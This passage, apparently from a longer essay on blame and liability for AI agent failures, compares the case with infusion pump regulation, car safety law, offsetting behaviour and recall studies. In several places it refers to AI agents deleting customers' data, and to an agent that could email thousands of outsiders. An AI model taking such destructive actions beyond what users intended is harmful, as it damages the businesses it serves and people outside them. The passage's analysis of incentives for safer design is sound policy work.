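There is a good case that the law largely follows public opinion. Jurors are members of the public, and lawyers decide which cases to take by guessing what jurors will think. Most civil cases settle, and the same guess affects the settlement amount. The two Tesla verdicts are consistent with this. One jury cleared the company because the driver was distracted, and the other found Tesla partly at fault but assigned the driver twice its share. Politicians and regulators respond to public concern too. The FTC's inquiry and the bills in Congress all followed a summer of alarming incidents, and most targeted the companies the public already blamed.

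The argument that the law corrects public blame is strongest where judges or legislators have decided in advance which excuses count. The tribunal in *Moffatt* and the court in the German case both rejected the "users can check" defence. AB 316 bars defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, whatever jurors believe about such systems. The EU directive stops a manufacturer from reducing its payment to an outside victim by blaming a careless user. None of these rules requires the public to change its view of users.

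Courts can also uncover facts that change people's minds. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the victims' lawyers in *Benavides* hired an outside expert to recover crash data from the car's computer after Tesla said it did not have the data. The jurors could then consider what the car had detected before the crash, as well as what McGee had done. Readers of the first news reports, years earlier, could have known only that a driver had reached for his phone.

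The law seems to correct blame best for outsiders and people with serious injuries, and least well for businesses whose own agents delete their data. Those businesses have usually accepted a limit on damages, fall outside the EU directive, and may lose any claim if a jury finds them mostly at fault. The clinics could recover at most $2,400 from the vendor, which would pay for six hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour.

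## What companies did when fault moved to them

The clinics have little to gain from suing, so pressure for a safer agent would have to come from elsewhere. The closest evidence of how companies respond to such pressure comes from older industries. For years, people blamed infusion pump accidents in hospitals mainly on nurses, and car accidents mainly on drivers. Regulators and critics then shifted attention to the products' design.

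### The nurse and the extra zero

An infusion pump delivers a drug or other fluid into a patient's body, usually at a rate a nurse types on a keypad. *Infusion pumps targeted for tighter FDA scrutiny* (O'Reilly, 2010) describes a nurse who meant to give 20 millilitres an hour of heparin, a blood thinner. The keypad malfunctioned and the pump delivered 200. Some pumps had a fault called key bounce, in which one press counted as two. Anyone who checked the pump afterwards could easily have concluded that the nurse had typed an extra zero.

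Stobbe (2010), in *FDA stepping up oversight of drug pumps*, reports that people had blamed many drug pump problems on human error, with doctors or nurses thinking they had mistyped. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, came to believe that software and design caused many of these problems.

From 2005 to 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of harm or malfunction involving pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen were Class I, the most serious kind, meaning the product had a reasonable chance of causing serious injury or death. The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) found problems across manufacturers and types of pump, and concluded that many came from poor design and engineering.

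The agency argued that bad design could lead users to make mistakes. Some screens, for instance, did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If a pump expects kilograms and a nurse enters 154 for a patient who weighs 154 pounds, the patient will get 2.2 times the right dose. An investigator could accurately call this a use error and still recommend changing the screen.

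The FDA gave different figures for how many people died. Its press release of April 2010 mentioned "more than 500 deaths" over five years, but on the day of the announcement Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, told reporters the figure was 710. *Infusing Patients Safely* (2010), a report by the medical technology association AAMI on a summit it held with the FDA, also gives 710, for the period from 1 January 2005 to 31 December 2009. That figure is better because it is exact and covers stated dates, though the vaguer one in the press release was also correct.

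Both figures are counts of deaths reported in connection with a pump. The pump may not have caused them, since a patient who needs an infusion may die for other reasons. Shuren still thought 710 was probably too low, because many incidents go unreported.

### What the FDA demanded

The agency had dealt with pump problems one manufacturer at a time. In April 2010 it wrote to every manufacturer and published draft guidance for the whole industry. Before clearing a new pump for sale, it asked companies for detailed engineering information and for tests in the places where people would use the pump, such as a hospital ward or a home. It also warned that it might inspect a factory before clearance, and offered to check companies' software for errors.

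The FDA published the final version in December 2014, more than four and a half years later. It recommended that manufacturers submit a "safety assurance case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the pump's design deals with the hazards of its intended use. The agency had planned to turn the draft into a regulation, but the final guidance was not legally binding. Manufacturers still had a strong reason to follow it because they needed the FDA's clearance to sell a pump.

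Moving fault to manufacturers is less useful if nobody can tell them what to fix. The guidance also says that manufacturers had listed the cause of a problem as "unknown" in some reports, and that later analyses traced many of those problems to design. Manufacturers at the summit complained that they often couldn't get the data they needed to find a root cause. Hospitals did not have to report near misses, and the summit's participants saw no safe way for hospitals and companies to investigate failures together.

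Manufacturers responded by including safety cases in 30 applications between April 2010 and August 2012, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*. They took longer to answer the agency's questions, but withdrew fewer applications and had more pumps cleared. Inspectors visited all 20 registered manufacturers in a programme that began in November 2011. The agency later reported that inspection findings had improved and that companies were correcting the faults inspectors found.

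This is direct evidence that pressure increased safety effort, though it comes from the agency that applied the pressure. It doesn't show whether fewer patients were harmed.

### Whether the pumps became safer

Recalls rose at first. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) examined 70 of the most serious recalls from 2001 to 2017 and found that 53% were in the four years from 2012 to 2015. The new inspections are probably a better explanation than worsening pumps, because manufacturers under closer scrutiny find more faults and can less easily ignore them.

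Gao and colleagues also list the cause that the FDA assigned to each recall. The agency named device design in 28 cases and use error in one. These counts exaggerate the role of design, because a recall is a remedy for a faulty product and would not follow from a nurse simply misreading a prescription.

Later figures are even harder to interpret. The FDA's *TPLC* database has current totals for general-purpose pumps, which are only one of the types the agency counted in 2010.

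| | 2005–2009, all external pumps | More recent, general-purpose pumps only |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | About 56,000 in five years | 888,020 in 2022 and 53,488 in 2025 |
| Most serious recalls | 14 | 46, posted from 2021 to early 2026 |

The recent reports are less alarming than the table suggests, because the most common problems are cracks and corrosion, and about half of the reports record no effect on a patient. According to MedTech Dive, reports about medical devices have increased in general because companies sell more devices and because the FDA ended a programme that had kept some events out of the normal count. An engineer at the patient safety organisation ECRI told the site that recall counts are also unreliable for comparing pumps, since hospitals use pumps so heavily that a one-in-a-million fault can hurt someone every day.

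Use errors did not disappear. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* cites a study that found errors in up to 60% of infusions, although these included incomplete labels as well as wrong doses. No figure is available for how many deaths the 2010 initiative prevented, if any.

### Baxter's slow repair

A company can take years to act after officials find it at fault. Baxter, which made the Colleague pump, accepted a court order in June 2006 to correct the pump's faults. In April 2010 it proposed to start its latest round of corrections in May 2012 and finish in 2013. The FDA (2010) called this timetable unacceptable and ordered Baxter to recall and destroy every Colleague pump in the country and to give customers a refund or a replacement.

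The recall covered up to 200,000 pumps. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA orders Baxter International to recall and destroy faulty hospital pumps* (2010) reported that Baxter expected it to cost $400 million to $600 million, or roughly $2,000 to $3,000 a pump. Baxter's chief executive admitted that the situation had "languished far beyond what it should have".

Baxter had been formally responsible for the faults for almost four years without adequately fixing them. The faults may have been hard to fix, but the company also had a financial reason to delay, because hospitals could keep using the pumps in the meantime. The 2010 order ended that use, but hospitals had two years to switch because removing every pump at once would have endangered patients.

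Replacing the pumps did not end the problems. In its order, the FDA mentioned the Sigma Spectrum as a replacement Baxter could offer. MedTech Dive reports that Sigma Spectrum pumps were recalled in December 2020, after 17,493 complaints about unplanned shutdowns and 16 reports of serious injuries.

### How carmakers lost the argument about drivers

American carmakers and the safety groups they helped fund long blamed crashes on bad driving. Their remedies were driver training, policing and better roads. By the early 1960s, critics such as the physician William Haddon were distinguishing the cause of a crash from the cause of the injuries. They argued that a driver might cause the crash, but a rigid steering column could make an otherwise survivable crash fatal, and only the manufacturer could change the column.

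The lawyer Ralph Nader took this argument to the public in 1965 with his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the Chevrolet Corvair in particular. He also criticised the government for lax standards that, as ABC17 News puts it, "required drivers to be perfect to avoid an accident". General Motors, which made the Corvair, hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966. That September, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. Haddon became the first head of the agency that enforced them.

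General Motors redesigned the Corvair's rear suspension for the 1965 model year, before the book came out. Lawsuits over the older design may have influenced that decision, but the public campaign came too late to have caused it. The campaign had a larger effect on Congress, which passed a law covering every manufacturer, including those no journalist had criticised.

### How many lives the standards saved

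The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which now sets the standards, estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012 (NHTSA, 2015). The yearly figure rose from 115 to 27,621 in that time, according to Safety+Health's *NHTSA*. In the more recent *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the agency estimated that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, with benefits of $17.3 trillion and costs of roughly $1 trillion.

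The law accounts for only part of this, since manufacturers fitted some features before the rules required them, or on more cars than the rules covered. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separated these voluntary features from those that the rules brought about. The rules accounted for 56% of the costs and 63% of the net benefits. The other 37% of net benefits, worth about $6 trillion, came from the voluntary features.

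Manufacturers may have added those features because customers wanted them, because they feared lawsuits, or to prepare for a rule they expected. Public blame could have contributed to all three. The 37% is therefore a rough upper limit on what blame achieved without a rule, and the true figure is probably much lower.

Users also deserve some credit. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reports that seat belts saved more than 330,000 of the 613,501 lives, and a belt works only if someone fastens it. The federal government required belts in new cars by 1968, but no state required people to wear them until New York did in 1984. Designing a safeguard into the product and penalising users who ignored it complemented each other.

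### Peltzman's objection

The economist Sam Peltzman thought the first standards had no real benefits. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that drivers in safer cars take more risks because a crash is less likely to hurt them. Economists call this offsetting behaviour.

Peltzman compared actual death rates with an estimate of what they would have been without the 1966 rules. In a 2016 interview with Chicago Booth Review, he recalled that a research assistant had looked for a benefit and couldn't find any. By his account, the rules made cars safer to crash in but led to more crashes, and extra deaths among pedestrians and other people outside the car cancelled out the lives saved inside it.

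This objection also suggests a possible weakness in NHTSA's estimates. An engineer can work out how many people would have died in last year's crashes without seat belts. But if some of those crashes happened because belts led people to drive faster, this estimate of the lives saved would leave out the deaths caused by the faster driving.

Other researchers soon disputed Peltzman's result. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed out that several earlier studies had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants, and criticised how Peltzman drew conclusions from national trends. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also used data over time and found some offsetting, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of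 Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no sign of offsetting.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found that drivers offset some of the benefit of safety features, but that these tests used totals for whole states or countries, which can hide what individual drivers do. They instead used data on individual drivers to study airbags and antilock brakes. After adjusting for cautious drivers being more likely to get these features, they found that the features had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster journeys.

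Racing drivers may do the same. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers win by going faster, so they have far more reason than commuters to drive faster when their cars become safer.

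These studies suggest that offsetting is likely for most features but unlikely to be complete. The amount probably depends on whether people notice the safeguard. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working and may drive faster as a result. They don't notice that the steering column is designed to collapse in a crash, so it doesn't lead them to drive faster.

Users of agents could respond in a similar way. If an agent can undo any deletion for thirty days, the bookkeeper has less reason to read its plan before approving it. In the worked model from economic theory, where users bear all the harm, a vendor that made its product four times as safe would reduce harm by 75% if users stayed equally careful. If users instead took only as much care as was in their own interest, harm would fall by 50%. That is still a large improvement, and users would also save effort.

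Peltzman's concern for pedestrians also applies here. An undo button protects the clinics' own records, but it can't recall an email the agent has sent to 9,000 pet owners. If the button makes the bookkeeper less careful with all tasks, people outside the clinics may be worse off. A vendor that wants to avoid this should also safeguard actions that affect outsiders.

### Statistical studies of companies

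The pump and car histories each cover one industry, so they can't show what usually happens after a company is blamed. Researchers have used recalls, patents and changes in the law to look for patterns across many companies.

*The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013) covers 27 makes of car from 1995 to 2011, with 459 yearly observations. After larger recalls, a make tended to have fewer injuries and fewer recalls in later years, partly because its cars became more reliable. A recall costs money and publicly identifies the manufacturer as responsible for the fault, so this is close to the effect that public blame is supposed to have. But a make will often do better after an unusually bad year anyway, and it is difficult to rule out that explanation completely.

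A company may learn more from a failure if it chooses to accept fault. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) examined recalls by carmakers in the American market from 1966 to 1999. They counted a company as having learned if regulators forced fewer recalls on it later. Companies learned more from voluntary recalls than from forced ones, which they attribute partly to shallower learning after a forced recall, when a company may do only what it must. Baxter's record before 2010 fits that description. Companies that volunteer may also be better run, in which case forcing a recall reduces learning less than the comparison suggests.

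Unclear responsibility could also make individuals less likely to learn from failures. In *My Bad!* (2014), Myers, Staats and Gino argue that people learn more from a failure when they see it as their own, and that they tend to look for outside causes when responsibility is ambiguous. Responsibility for an agent failure is nearly always ambiguous, so an engineer at a vendor could sincerely believe that someone else should learn from it. The research was on individuals, though, and a company can assign a team to investigate a failure whatever its engineers think.

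Liability can also discourage useful products. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) describes one case. Around 1990, after a manufacturer of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of material for the implants. DuPont won nearly all of the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the material. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patents for such implants then fell by roughly a third compared with patents for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly.

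A developer that sells access to a model for others to build into agents is in a similar position to those suppliers. If it earned $500 a year from a small product maker and expected $5,000 in legal costs, it would stop serving that customer, however useful the agent was. Congress protected the suppliers of implant materials with a law in 1998. A similar law for model developers would keep models available to small companies, but it would also protect developers whose models were at fault.

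An earlier study by Galasso and Luo, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), points to a benefit of blaming users. Medical device patents fell after American states limited how much patients could recover in lawsuits against doctors and hospitals. The likely explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that makes mistakes less likely, so limiting their liability gave inventors less reason to develop it.

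This is a serious objection to the worry about blaming users of agents. An IT manager who expects to be blamed for a deletion might insist on an agent with read-only access, and a vendor that wanted the sale would have to build one. But this works only if the manager can tell which products are safer. Hospitals have purchasing departments and specialist evaluators to judge that, while the clinics have only one busy IT manager.

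### Separating blame from rules and information

Public blame was only one of the pressures on these companies, and often an indirect one. With infusion pumps, it seems that hospitals and manufacturers filed reports, the FDA found a pattern in them, and the agency then demanded more from manufacturers. News coverage of the 2010 initiative followed the agency's decision, and there is little sign of a public outcry before it.

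Better information mattered at the start because only someone who could compare thousands of reports would notice that nurses in different hospitals were all apparently typing extra zeros. Blaming individual nurses made the pattern harder to see, since nurses who believed the mistake was their own had no reason to report a keypad fault. On this evidence, blaming users does harm mainly by hiding design problems from the people who could demand a fix.

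Regulation then gave companies a reason to act on the information. Baxter knew about its pump's faults for years, but knowing about them and being formally at fault were evidently not enough to make it act. The threat of losing every pump it had in American hospitals ended the delay.

Public anger seems to have played a bigger part with cars, because it helped to pass the 1966 Act. Anger at a manufacturer can matter a great deal through politics even if it has little direct effect on how the manufacturer designs its next product. A habit of blaming users could also do its greatest damage through politics, by making a law seem unnecessary. Support for liability and stricter testing among British respondents to YouGov's poll suggests that blaming users hasn't had this effect with AI companies, at least in Britain.

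None of the evidence isolates blame completely. Studies of recalls come closest, but a recall brings publicity, expense and new information all at once.

### Hardware and weekly updates

Companies that sell agents can fix their products much faster than these older manufacturers could. Baxter's corrections would have taken until 2013, and a new car standard does little for people still driving old cars. Railway, by contrast, extended its undo feature within four days of the PocketOS deletion. Evidence from the older industries may therefore understate how readily software companies respond to pressure.

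Cheap repairs also reduce the pressure to get a product right before release. A pump manufacturer that sells a bad keypad may have to pay thousands of dollars to replace each one, so early testing looks worthwhile. A software company can send a correction to every customer for almost nothing, so it may release an agent and find its faults afterward. Customers bear the loss if the agent deletes their data before the correction arrives.

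Fixes to agents can also be less permanent than fixes to pumps. A repaired pump keypad works until something wears out, but an agent that asks before deleting files this month may stop asking after the vendor changes the underlying model, and the product maker may not notice until a customer complains. A single recall-style correction is therefore less useful for an agent, unless the vendor repeats the relevant test with every update.

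Regulators would struggle to keep up with agents if they worked as they did with pumps. The FDA took from April 2010 to December 2014 to finalise its pump guidance, long enough for an agent vendor to release more than two hundred weekly updates. A rule that specified a particular prompt or type of permission might be out of date before it applied. The safety assurance case is easier to adapt because the company must identify the hazards and show how its current design handles them. The vendor of the clinics' agent would have to explain why a prompt that appeared two hundred times in a week was still an effective safeguard.
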